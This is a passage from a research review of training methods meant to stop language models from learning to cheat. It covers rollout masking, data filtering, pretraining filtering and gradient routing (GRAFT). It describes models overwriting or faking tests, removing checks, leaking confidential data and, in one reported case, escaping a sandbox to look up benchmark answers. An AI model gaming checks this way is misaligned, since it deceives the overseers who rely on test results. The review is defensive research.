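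Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the bias. It was probably not the visible actions, because the biased teacher's surviving trajectories were on average more cautious than the control's. The researchers suggest that the filter itself may have created the signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's output, leaving 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 task prompts in the three runs. The gaps in the data depended on where the teacher tended to delete things, so the set as a whole could reveal the bias even if each remaining trajectory was harmless. With larger Qwen models, the filter kept most of the data and students still acquired the bias, so transfer doesn't require such heavy filtering.

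Removing only the offending steps leaves the rest of each trajectory in the training data. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent interferes with other programs, for instance by shutting one down to free resources. Gemini then deleted the harmful steps. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on each dataset and tested whether it would leak confidential information when given the opportunity.

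| Fine-tuning data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Benign trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Benign trajectories from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful trajectories with the harmful steps deleted | 24.6% |
| Harmful trajectories, unfiltered | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference, while writing benign trajectories from the start lowered the rate by more than nine points. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent had spread through the whole trajectory. Another possible reason is that Gemini, which did the filtering, was also instructed to delete steps in which the agent checked its own permissions or the available resources, and an agent trained on the filtered data may become less careful about access. The leaking test used a single prompt, so the exact rates may not hold for other wordings.

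### When the survivors are safe to train on

Filtering worked in *Countdown-Code* under favourable conditions. The teacher came from a different model family than the students, it rarely cheated, no prompt had encouraged it to cheat, and the check for cheating was exact. Each experiment where filtering failed lacked at least one of these conditions. The perfect-labels experiment used a prompt that asked for cheating, and the agent experiments used a teacher with a strong bias or a prompt that called for harmful steps. In most of the subliminal experiments, the teacher and the student were copies of the same model.

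Hidden signals in the text are not a good explanation for the four masked LeetCode runs that ended in cheating. Subliminal learning moves a student towards a teacher that differs from it, but in reinforcement learning the teacher and the student are always the same model. When a model trains on its own current output under an unchanged prompt, the average gradient is zero if every sample counts equally and nothing is removed. The surviving rollouts in those runs also openly contained fake tests.

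The risk returns when a developer trains a different copy of the model on the filtered rollouts. Suppose a reinforcement learning run ends in widespread cheating, and the developer keeps only the honest rollouts and fine-tunes the original model on them. The model that generated the rollouts is then strongly biased and has the same base as the student, as in the experiment with the deleting agent. Methods such as STaR restart from the original model in each round, so they would do this routinely if the current model had learned to cheat. Taking rollouts from before the cheating began, or from a model of another family, should reduce the risk.

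A broader filter would also help where the problem is visible. In 20% of the reasoning traces in the perfect-labels data, the model pointed out that a test was wrong. A filter could have dropped these traces along with those in which the model planned to pass the tests. One of the experimenters predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The prediction was lower for GPT-4o-mini because it had written the data, so part of the effect may be subliminal, and no such filter would catch that part.

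Inspecting the examples is the wrong way to test for that component. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Dang and colleagues recommend also testing the student on ambiguous tasks where the behaviour is possible but nobody has asked for it.

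## Whether the behaviour returns when conditions change

A violation rate describes a model only under the conditions of the measurement. After release, users write different prompts, developers train the model further, and a safeguard used in training may be missing. In each case, the tendency to break the rule should stay roughly where it was in the starting model, because a masked rollout adds no gradient. The exception is when training rewards similar behaviour in the unmasked rollouts, as it did in the LeetCode runs.

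That is only partly reassuring, because the starting model's tendency to break rules also depends on the conditions. Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09% on the LeetCode task, for example, doesn't show how often it would cheat if the prompt told it to. If masking doesn't change the model's tendencies, the violation rate will stay high under prompts where it was high from the start.

### When the prompt asks for cheating

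Ward and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning on data from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of tasks in which an AI agent works at a computer's command line and a program checks the result. *Terminal Wrench* took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, added a prompt to each that asked for hacks, and ran more than 40,000 trials. It found 331 tasks whose checks an agent can exploit and recorded 3,632 exploits.

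Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on trajectories from stronger models, half of which cheated according to a judge model. In one version, they removed every cheating trajectory before training. They then tested each trained model on 99 new tasks, with up to 64 turns per task, once with ordinary instructions and once with a prompt that told the model to subvert the intended solution.

When asked to cheat, the model trained on perfectly filtered data did so on about 30% of the tasks, the same as Qwen3-32B before any training. When not asked, both cheated on fewer than about 5%. Both results fit the prediction. They also show that a model that rarely cheats under ordinary prompts may still cheat much more often when asked.

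A weak filter did worse. When the researchers removed only a random fifth of the cheating trajectories, about 44% of the remaining training set was still cheats. The model trained on that set cheated on more than about 5% of tasks even when nobody asked it to, and so did the model trained on all the trajectories.

Each method had only one training run. With 99 tasks, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest change, but it does rule out a large one. Fine-tuning on honest solutions evidently didn't make the model much less willing to cheat on request.

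Ward and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to cheat when told to may simply be failing to follow instructions. *Terminal Wrench* is an example of a legitimate request to cheat. Its builders needed agents that would look for exploits so that benchmark maintainers could repair their checks, and a model that never cheated would have been useless for this. But a request can also come from someone with no authority to make it, for instance through text planted in a file that the agent reads. Filtering doesn't teach the model to distinguish between these cases, because it doesn't change how the model responds to requests to cheat.

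The filter prevented cheating in the sense that training did not add to the model's tendency to cheat under either prompt, but it did not bring the rate below the starting model's. A developer who wants a lower rate would need a method that actively changes the behaviour. Penalties do that, and their effect can carry over to new tasks, as it did in *Countdown-Code*. A model trained with gradient routing on the *Terminal Wrench* data never cheated, even when asked to.

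### When the context resembles the training data

An explicit request is easy to test for, but other cues are harder to anticipate. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, to misbehave in unrelated conversations too. They tried three remedies: mixing the bad examples with good ones, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. With each, the models looked normal on the usual test questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad part of the training data.

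In one experiment, researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave one 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. Its accuracy on a standard truthfulness test hadn't changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

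The effect was much larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations, then tested the models on questions unrelated to programming, both without a system prompt and with one that asked for the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python-string format |
|---|---|---|---|
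| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

None of this tests masking directly, because the bad examples stayed in the training data. It is still relevant to masks that miss some violations, because the missed violations are also diluted among acceptable rollouts. A filter would have to remove about 97% of the insecure examples to reduce the share of insecure code from 90% to 20%. For GPT-4o, that reduction lowered the rate of misaligned answers under the Python format by less than three percentage points. Even a mixture with 5% insecure code produced misaligned answers in this format.

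A smaller share of bad examples does not reduce misalignment in every context. On some questions, misaligned answers were most common when an intermediate share of the training data was insecure code, and became rarer as that share grew. The researchers trained six models at several of the shares to check that this wasn't noise.

Systematic misses could be especially troublesome. If a detector misses cheating in only one kind of task, the remaining rollouts link cheating to that kind of task, just as the fish recipes linked poison to fish. The model could then behave well on a general test but cheat on that kind of task. A developer who uses an imperfect mask should therefore test the finished model on prompts that resemble the cases the detector is most likely to miss, as well as on a representative sample.

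Inoculation prompting left different triggers for the misbehaviour. These included the prompt used in training and harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own output or when the examples included reasoning. This is mildly encouraging for reinforcement learning, where the model always trains on its own output, although these experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

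*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combined inoculation prompting with extra training examples of self-report. It tested GPT-4.1 under eight system prompts, including an empty one, "You are a truthful assistant", and one telling the model to be malicious. The combination reduced the misalignment that carried over from the inoculation prompt to the others.

### When reinforcement learning continues without the mask

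Suppose a developer masks cheating throughout one training run and later trains the model again on a task with the same loophole, but without a detector. The earlier calculation for a filter that misses some cheats applies here too. Under its rather crude assumption that cheating keeps the same advantage over honest work throughout training, the time until half the rollouts cheat depends only on the logarithm of the starting odds of cheating.

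| Cheating rate when the mask comes off | Time to reach 50%, relative to a start at 0.09% |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.67 |
| 0.09% | 1.00 |
| 0.009% | 1.33 |

If the mask held the rate at 0.09%, the model should discover the loophole in the second run about as fast as it would have in an unmasked first run, where Qwen3-4B took 80 to 100 steps. If the rate had risen to 0.9%, roughly where the first round of masked LeetCode runs ended, discovery would take only two thirds as long. A penalty that cut the rate to a tenth would make discovery take only a third longer.

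The filtered model in *Countdown-Code* went through unmasked training of this kind without starting to cheat. But the same model didn't learn to cheat without the fine-tuning either, so the filter had again left it behaving about as it did before fine-tuning.

### Filtering before the model learns anything

Removing material from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, can have a more durable effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents about viruses and laboratory methods that could be relevant to biological weapons.

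Their filter began with a list of keywords. The stricter version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of the main pretraining data. In the milder version, a classifier also checked the flagged documents from the final stage of pretraining and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. On test questions where the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

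The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about the filtered subjects. They used each document twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, while methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

One of those methods, *circuit breaking*, scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, without trying to restore the knowledge. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. The articles were enough to undo the suppression, but they couldn't supply facts that the filtered models had never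 seen.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. They expect that getting the training data would be harder. The fine-tuning documents came from a project that reportedly spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and test questions.

Besides leaving facts out, they tried adding documents with false information about the same subjects. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

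### Missing knowledge and unrewarded behaviour

Masking during reinforcement learning can't keep a model from learning how to break the rules, because the model has already learned this in pretraining. It can write a function that checks nothing, and sometimes does. The mask stops the reward from making that function more likely, but the ability stays in the weights, and a later training run or prompt could bring it out.

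How hard a behaviour is to restore depends on whether the model can produce it at all. In the LeetCode runs, the model at first overwrote a test about once every four steps, which was enough for reinforcement learning to get started. If a task instead required ten specific facts the model had never seen, and it guessed each correctly one time in a hundred, it would get all ten right once in $10^{20}$ attempts. No realistic number of rollouts would include a success to reinforce, so someone would have to supply the facts.

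The filtered models answered well without any further training when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a passage in the prompt. Missing knowledge may therefore be a fairly weak barrier for an agent that can search the web.

Filtering pretraining data also seems to work less well against tendencies than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by other researchers, who filtered out toxic and other harmful text. The resulting models sometimes resisted harmful prompts less well than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested one family of the filtered models and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning any better either.

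They suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the data, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. This is a hypothesis, and their experiments covered only one field of knowledge. If it is right, cheating on tests belongs with tendencies like rudeness, because a model that can program well enough to solve the problem can also write a function that returns True. A developer therefore couldn't keep the model from learning this cheat in pretraining without removing much of what makes the model useful.

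### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, gives an idea of how much ability remains when developers remove a subject late in training. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of domains. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so that anyone could download and modify them, and wanted to limit their use in cyberattacks.

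The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed material on attacks and on finding vulnerabilities from both the reinforcement learning environments and the mid-training data, which a model reads between pretraining and the final stages. Moonshot kept the general programming tasks. This goes further than masking rollouts, since the model never attempted the removed tasks. It is milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because Kimi K3 had already finished pretraining.

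Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so the two can be compared directly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material removed | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material kept | 90.5% |

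The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training raised the score by 57.2 points with the material included and by 47.7 points without it. About five sixths of the improvement therefore came without the removed material, presumably because the model became better at programming and agentic tasks in general. A narrow label causes the same problem in masking, because the neighbouring tasks that remain in training can teach most of what the developer tried to leave out.

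The test measures what the model can do when asked, and is weak evidence of what it does unasked. Kimi K3 scored much lower, yet it had already drawn attention in August 2026 for escaping from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can also train it on the missing material, and the comparison suggests that this training would have a fairly small gap to close.

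### When a mask on actions comes off

Game-playing agents provide an older and more direct test of what happens when a safeguard is removed. In many games, most conceivable moves are illegal at any given moment. Trainers commonly use *invalid action masking*, which sets the logits of illegal moves to a huge negative number so that the softmax gives them almost zero probability. This mask acts before the agent moves, whereas the rollout masks described so far let the violation happen and then drop it from the update.

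The two kinds of mask have nearly the same objective, though. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the agent's original probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $p(s)$ the total probability of the valid actions. With the mask on, the agent chooses a valid action with probability

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(s)}$$

Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the update with the mask is the correct policy gradient for $\pi'$. For a single decision, it therefore maximises $\bar r$, the average reward among valid actions. Masking rollouts before computing the baseline maximises the same quantity, and the objective again does not depend on $p$. The logits of the invalid actions get a gradient of exactly zero.

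The researchers trained agents in a small real-time strategy game, in which a worker earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. A game lasts at most 200 steps. At each step, the agent first picks a unit by choosing a square on the map. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so a larger map has many more invalid choices. After training the agents with the mask, the researchers tested them without it. The table gives averages over four seeds.

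| Map size | Share of squares that are valid | Points with the mask | Points without it | Invalid squares chosen per game without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents did about equally well on every map while the mask was on. When it was removed, they lost between a sixth and more than half of their points, and on the two largest maps at least three quarters of their choices were invalid. They still did far better than chance. On the largest map, an agent choosing squares at random would make an invalid choice more than 99% of the time.

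The softmax explains how agents can improve without any gradient on the invalid actions. Suppose all the logits start at 0, and training raises the better valid square's logit to 3 and lowers the other valid square's to −3. The two valid squares then have a combined weight of $e^3 + e^{-3} \approx 20.1$, while each invalid square keeps a weight of 1. The agent would choose a valid square 59% of the time on the smallest map, which has 14 invalid squares, but only 3% of the time on the largest, which has 574. In a real network the squares also share weights, so the numbers will differ, but the same learning helps much less when there are more invalid squares.

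The smallest map also allows a fair comparison with penalties. An agent trained without a mask, but penalised 0.01 points for each invalid action, scored 40 and almost never chose an invalid square. Agents with neither a mask nor a penalty scored 30.3 and chose about two invalid squares per game, while agents trained with a mask that was then removed chose 64. An invalid action wastes a step, so the agents with neither a mask nor a penalty had a reason to avoid it and enough experience to learn to do so, experience that the mask had prevented the other agents from getting.

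On the larger maps the result was reversed, and the masked agents did better than the penalised ones. The penalised agents scored at most 1 point on average, whatever the size of the penalty. Most had learned to avoid invalid actions but hardly ever found a reward. The masked agents found their first reward almost immediately and still scored many of their points after the mask was removed. Huang and Ontañón therefore recommend the mask.

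That advice probably doesn't carry over to cheating in language models. In the game, nearly every action an untrained agent tries is invalid, so penalties discourage it from trying anything. When violations make up only 0.09% of rollouts, the model is rarely penalized and can still explore.

With rollout masking, a trainer can measure the true violation rate on the training prompts by counting the flagged rollouts before discarding them, as far as the detector is accurate. The mask doesn't change what the model produces, so switching it off at release doesn't change that rate. Being able to measure the rate is a practical advantage over action masking, which keeps the number of violations in the training log near zero, so the log doesn't show what the agent will do without the mask.

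Huang and Ontañón also tried a simpler version that chooses actions with the mask on but computes the gradient as if it were off. For a valid action, $\log\pi = \log p + \log\pi'$, where $\pi$ is the unmasked policy, $\pi'$ is the masked policy, and $p$ is the total probability that $\pi$ gives to valid actions. Each update therefore includes an extra term in $\nabla\log p$. With positive rewards and no baseline, this term would teach the agent to avoid invalid actions even without the mask. With an accurate baseline, it cancels on average, as it does when a trainer masks rollouts before computing the baseline. The simpler version scored about as well as the proper mask, but its policy changed drastically between updates. The researchers removed the mask only from agents trained with the proper version, so their results don't show whether the extra term would have made a lasting difference.

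### Agents trained behind a shield

A *safety shield*, a more elaborate safeguard of the same kind, checks each action an agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones with safe alternatives. What the agent learns depends on whether training credits the resulting reward to the proposed action or to its replacement.

Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe action in 20% of cases, and the shield replaces each one with an action that earns 1 point. The agent's own safe proposals earn 0.6 on average. If the trainer credits each proposal with whatever reward follows, the average reward is 0.68, so unsafe proposals have an advantage of +0.32 and safe ones −0.08. The agent learns to propose unsafe actions because the shield replaces them with actions that earn more, and it will be more dangerous without the shield than it was before training.

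If the trainer masks the replaced steps and computes the baseline from the rest, training doesn't directly make unsafe proposals more or less likely, and the agent should keep making them in roughly 20% of cases. The agent learns to act safely without the shield only if the trainer scores the unsafe proposal itself. A score of 0, for instance, gives unsafe proposals an advantage of −0.48. Developers face the same choice when they train a coding agent in a sandbox that blocks certain commands. They need to track how often the agent attempts a blocked command, because the number of blocked commands that run will be zero regardless of how they train the agent.

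## Masking parameters instead of whole rollouts

Masking stops the model from learning from flagged rollouts, but the model can still learn to cheat from the rollouts that remain. *Gradient routing* instead confines what the model learns from flagged rollouts to a chosen set of parameters, which the trainer deletes after training. The hope is that cheating learned from missed violations will collect in the same parameters and be deleted with them.

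An ordinary mask gives each rollout a single value, $m_i$, which applies to all the weights. Routing divides the weights into blocks and gives each rollout a separate value for each block $k$:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} m_{i,k}\, A_i\, \nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

### How gradient routing began

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which blocks or reweights the gradient as it travels backwards through the network and leaves the forward computation unchanged. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter language model and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of its internal state. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed those words.

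In an effect called *absorption*, routed examples build up features in one region of the network, and the model also uses those features on similar examples that nobody routed. This lowers its error on the unrouted examples, so training does less to build the same features elsewhere. Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering. With complete labels, a developer could delete all the bad examples, but when labels are incomplete, the model still learns from any that a filter misses.

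Cloud and colleagues tested this on children's stories, 20% of which mentioned forests or trees. They tried to train a model to predict those stories badly and the rest well. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did. However, routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text they routed.

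Cloud and colleagues also tried the method in reinforcement learning, with an agent that walks around a five-by-five grid until it reaches a diamond or a ghost. The trainer wants the agent to reach diamonds but can check which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent can see which squares the trainer is able to check. Agents trained on reward alone learned to avoid ghosts on squares the trainer could check and to seek out nearby ghosts on squares it couldn't. Cloud and colleagues routed the checked episodes into a diamond module and a ghost module, then used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares under observation, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many squares observed.

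### Removing a subject from a language model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed the gradients of the layers below and let some updates reach parameters that were supposed to stay clean. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the optimiser step.

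In each layer, the method reserves a small group of parameters for the subject to be removed. Text labelled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved group. For some of the text that is clearly about other subjects, the method switches the reserved group off, so the model learns to work without it. All other text, including whatever the labels missed, trains the whole network. At the end, the method sets the reserved parameters to zero.

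Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. With perfect labels, filtering was slightly better. When some labels were missing, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at every rate they tested, though the model's English was somewhat worse. In one run, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, all of which a filter would have left in the training data. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% as much. They call this ratio *leakage*. In the 64-million-parameter model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

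Those misses were random, which is the easier case. In a more realistic second experiment, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Labels for whole articles are bound to miss some biology, because articles on medicine or chemistry contain it too. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

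The table converts each model's loss into a compute penalty, which is how much less training an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The penalty should be high on biology text and low on everything else. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps on biology text the model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
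|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filter biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they used the same compute on fewer subjects. The effect of a conventional method, which scrambles a finished model's knowledge of biology, lasted only 50 steps of fine-tuning. SGTM's advantage over the narrow filter in the last column is probably not meaningful, because it disappeared when Shilov and colleagues compared models with equal general knowledge.

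In an online review of *Gradient Routing*, one reader thought absorption was probably crucial for large training runs but was unsure whether such methods could ever reduce performance by less than a factor of ten. The 5% penalty is far smaller, but it comes from a very small model. That model had also barely learned biology before the deletion, when its penalty on the subject was already 85%, so much of the apparent removal was a failure to learn. With looser masks and a larger reserved group, the biology penalty was 30% before the deletion and still 88% after it.

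Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied routing to larger models. They added a small module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, that developers could switch on or off. They measured performance as the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. With half of the labels missing, models scored 0.60 on the removed subjects under routing and 0.85 under filtering, where lower is better. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally well in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

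AE Studio, where most of that team works, calls the research preliminary and says Anthropic hasn't applied it to production models. Roland and colleagues also say they don't know whether later training stages such as reinforcement learning would preserve the separation between modules.

### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues moved routing into those later stages. Their method, *gradient routing adapter fine-tuning* (GRAFT), freezes the weights of a finished language model and adds two *adapters* of equal size, each a small group of new neurons in every layer. After training, the trainer keeps the *retain adapter* and deletes the *forget adapter*. Together, the two adapters increase Qwen3-8B's parameter count by about 0.7%.

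At each step, the model attempts the training task with both adapters on, and the detector flags some of the rollouts. Flagged rollouts keep their full reward. The trainer also collects rollouts from an *anchor environment*, a similar task without the loophole, where the model runs with the retain adapter alone. The table shows how strongly each kind of rollout updates each adapter.

| Rollout | Adapters switched on | Update to the retain adapter | Update to the forget adapter |
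|---|---|---|---|
| Training task, not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Training task, flagged | Both | None | Doubled |
| Anchor environment | Retain only | Normal | None |

The doubling makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter, so training doesn't specifically favour cheats that the detector misses. Without the doubling, the model as a whole would learn flagged cheats more slowly than missed ones, which would have the same effect as lowering the reward for flagged cheats.

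Two details described earlier also protect the retain adapter: the baseline leaves out flagged rollouts, and the modified Adam doesn't cancel the zero and the doubling.

The anchor environment is there because the final model would otherwise never run during training. Every rollout on the main task comes from the model with both adapters, so the retain adapter could come to depend on the other adapter and work badly alone.

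For the retain adapter, flagged rollouts are masked exactly as in the earlier sections. A cheat that isn't flagged still updates the retain adapter with its full reward. If GRAFT prevents more cheating than an ordinary mask, the difference must come from how the forget adapter affects the rest of training.

The kind of adapter also matters. Ward and colleagues tried LoRA first and found that it separated the behaviours less well than separate neurons did. Two LoRA corrections add up to a single change in the same weight matrix, and if each could represent any change, an unflagged rollout would update both identically, a problem that separate neurons don't have.

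### One detectable cheat out of three

The main experiment used the same *Countdown-Code* puzzles on which a penalty for one kind of cheat had led Qwen3-8B to another. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the contaminated examples from Khalifa and colleagues so that it would sometimes cheat. It then cheated in 4.7% of rollouts. In 2.0% it replaced the test with one that always passes, in 1.6% it removed the check that each number appears exactly once, and in 0.8% it changed the problem to an easier one. The detector flagged every rollout with a replaced test and no others.

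Training ran for 200 steps, with LeetCode problems as the anchor environment. The researchers measured the solve rate separately on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible.

| Treatment | Cheating after training | Solve rate without the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Most rollouts | Far below the starting model; two of three runs collapsed |
| Penalty on flagged rollouts | About 26%, by removing the number check | No better than GRAFT |
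| Both adapters learn from everything, then one is deleted | About 22% | About the same as GRAFT |
| GRAFT | Near zero | About 16 points above the starting model |

Under GRAFT, the model with both adapters on replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts, and deleting the forget adapter stopped nearly all of these replacements. The undetectable cheats never became more common than they were at the start.

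The third row is the best control for the routing because it uses the same adapters, learning rate and deletion as GRAFT and changes only which rollouts update which adapter. Deletion by itself therefore doesn't explain the result. Training on the anchor problems alone improved performance on the puzzles only slightly, so it doesn't explain the gain in solve rate either.

The exact size of that gain is unclear. Ward and colleagues put it at roughly 16 percentage points, but the rates in their appendix are 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the starting model, a difference of 19 points. GRAFT still cheated 1.6% of the time, according to the same appendix.

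GRAFT's lead also depended on the task. In a variant where only half of the puzzles had the loophole, every method led to about the same solve rate, and models trained with inoculation prompting cheated as little as those trained with GRAFT. Inoculation prompting doesn't need a detector during training, so it would be the simpler choice there.

### Learning from data full of cheats

In the supervised experiment on *Terminal Wrench*, Ward and colleagues gave GRAFT the same labels as the weak filter. These labels covered only a random fifth of the cheating trajectories, so the other four fifths trained both adapters, as the honest trajectories did. For anchors, they used a random 1% of the unlabelled data without removing the cheats. They consider this safe in supervised training because the dataset is fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning a cheat reinforced in the anchors would appear more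 often in later batches.

The finished GRAFT model didn't cheat on any of the 99 test tasks when a prompt told it to subvert the task, and the researchers found no attempts when they read the trajectories. Perfect filtering left the cheating rate at about 30%, the same as before training. The rate was about 80% when both adapters learned from everything and the researchers deleted one. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly under this prompt as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

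Zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and each method had only one training run. Without the prompt, GRAFT's advantage mostly disappeared. Nearly every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

After training, the model was less willing to cheat on request than it had been before. A mask can't be expected to do that, because it can only stop the model from learning to cheat from the data.

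### Three possible explanations

Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why the retain adapter learns so little from missed cheats.

Fewer missed cheats occur, because a model that already earns full reward with a cheat the detector catches gains little by finding another. Suppose cheats earn a reward of 1 and failures earn 0, and that sixteen rollouts on a hard puzzle include twelve flagged cheats, three honest failures and one missed cheat. The missed cheat earns only 0.19 more than the average rollout. If the twelve flagged cheats had been honest failures, it would have earned 0.94 more than average, and this kind of cheat would have spread about five times as fast.

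The protection works only by keeping missed cheats rare. Flagged rollouts don't count towards the baseline, so it is 0.25 here, the average reward of the four unflagged rollouts. The one missed cheat therefore has an advantage of 0.75 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and training reinforces it in the retain adapter.

This explanation fits the *Countdown-Code* run, where the undetectable cheats never spread. It can't account for the supervised result, because the training data there didn't depend on what the model was doing. It also fails for some of the toy tasks, where the model with both adapters produced undetectable cheats throughout training but stopped after the deletion.

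The forget adapter may make all cheating likely, including the forms that the detector misses. Training on each missed cheat would then change the model less. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on a token's own logit is one minus the token's probability, so raising that probability from 1% to 90% cuts the gradient from 0.99 to 0.10.

*Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a method built on this idea alone. Researchers train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the task. They then remove the first adapter. Loss on the task data starts lower when the first adapter is attached, as the explanation predicts. Across nine test setups, the method suppressed unwanted traits better on average than inoculation prompting, though the uncertainty was large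 and three setups were chosen to be hard for prompting. The method also suppressed some of what the model was supposed to learn. Nobody has studied it in reinforcement learning.

GRAFT beat a frozen adapter of this kind on the *Terminal Wrench* data, so a frozen adapter isn't enough to explain GRAFT's result. But GRAFT's forget adapter keeps learning during training, and it may work the same way but more effectively.

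**More of each update goes to the forget adapter.** The direct evidence for this effect, called absorption, is mixed. Shilov and colleagues measured the updates that unlabelled text would cause in their bilingual model, relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish, and changed them much more than English text did. But it changed the remaining parameters only slightly less than English did, which makes the very low leakage hard to explain. The researchers suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

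Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their toy tasks and didn't find a strong separation. They call their evidence for absorption weak. Roland and colleagues say nobody has directly checked whether absorption explains their results with missing labels.

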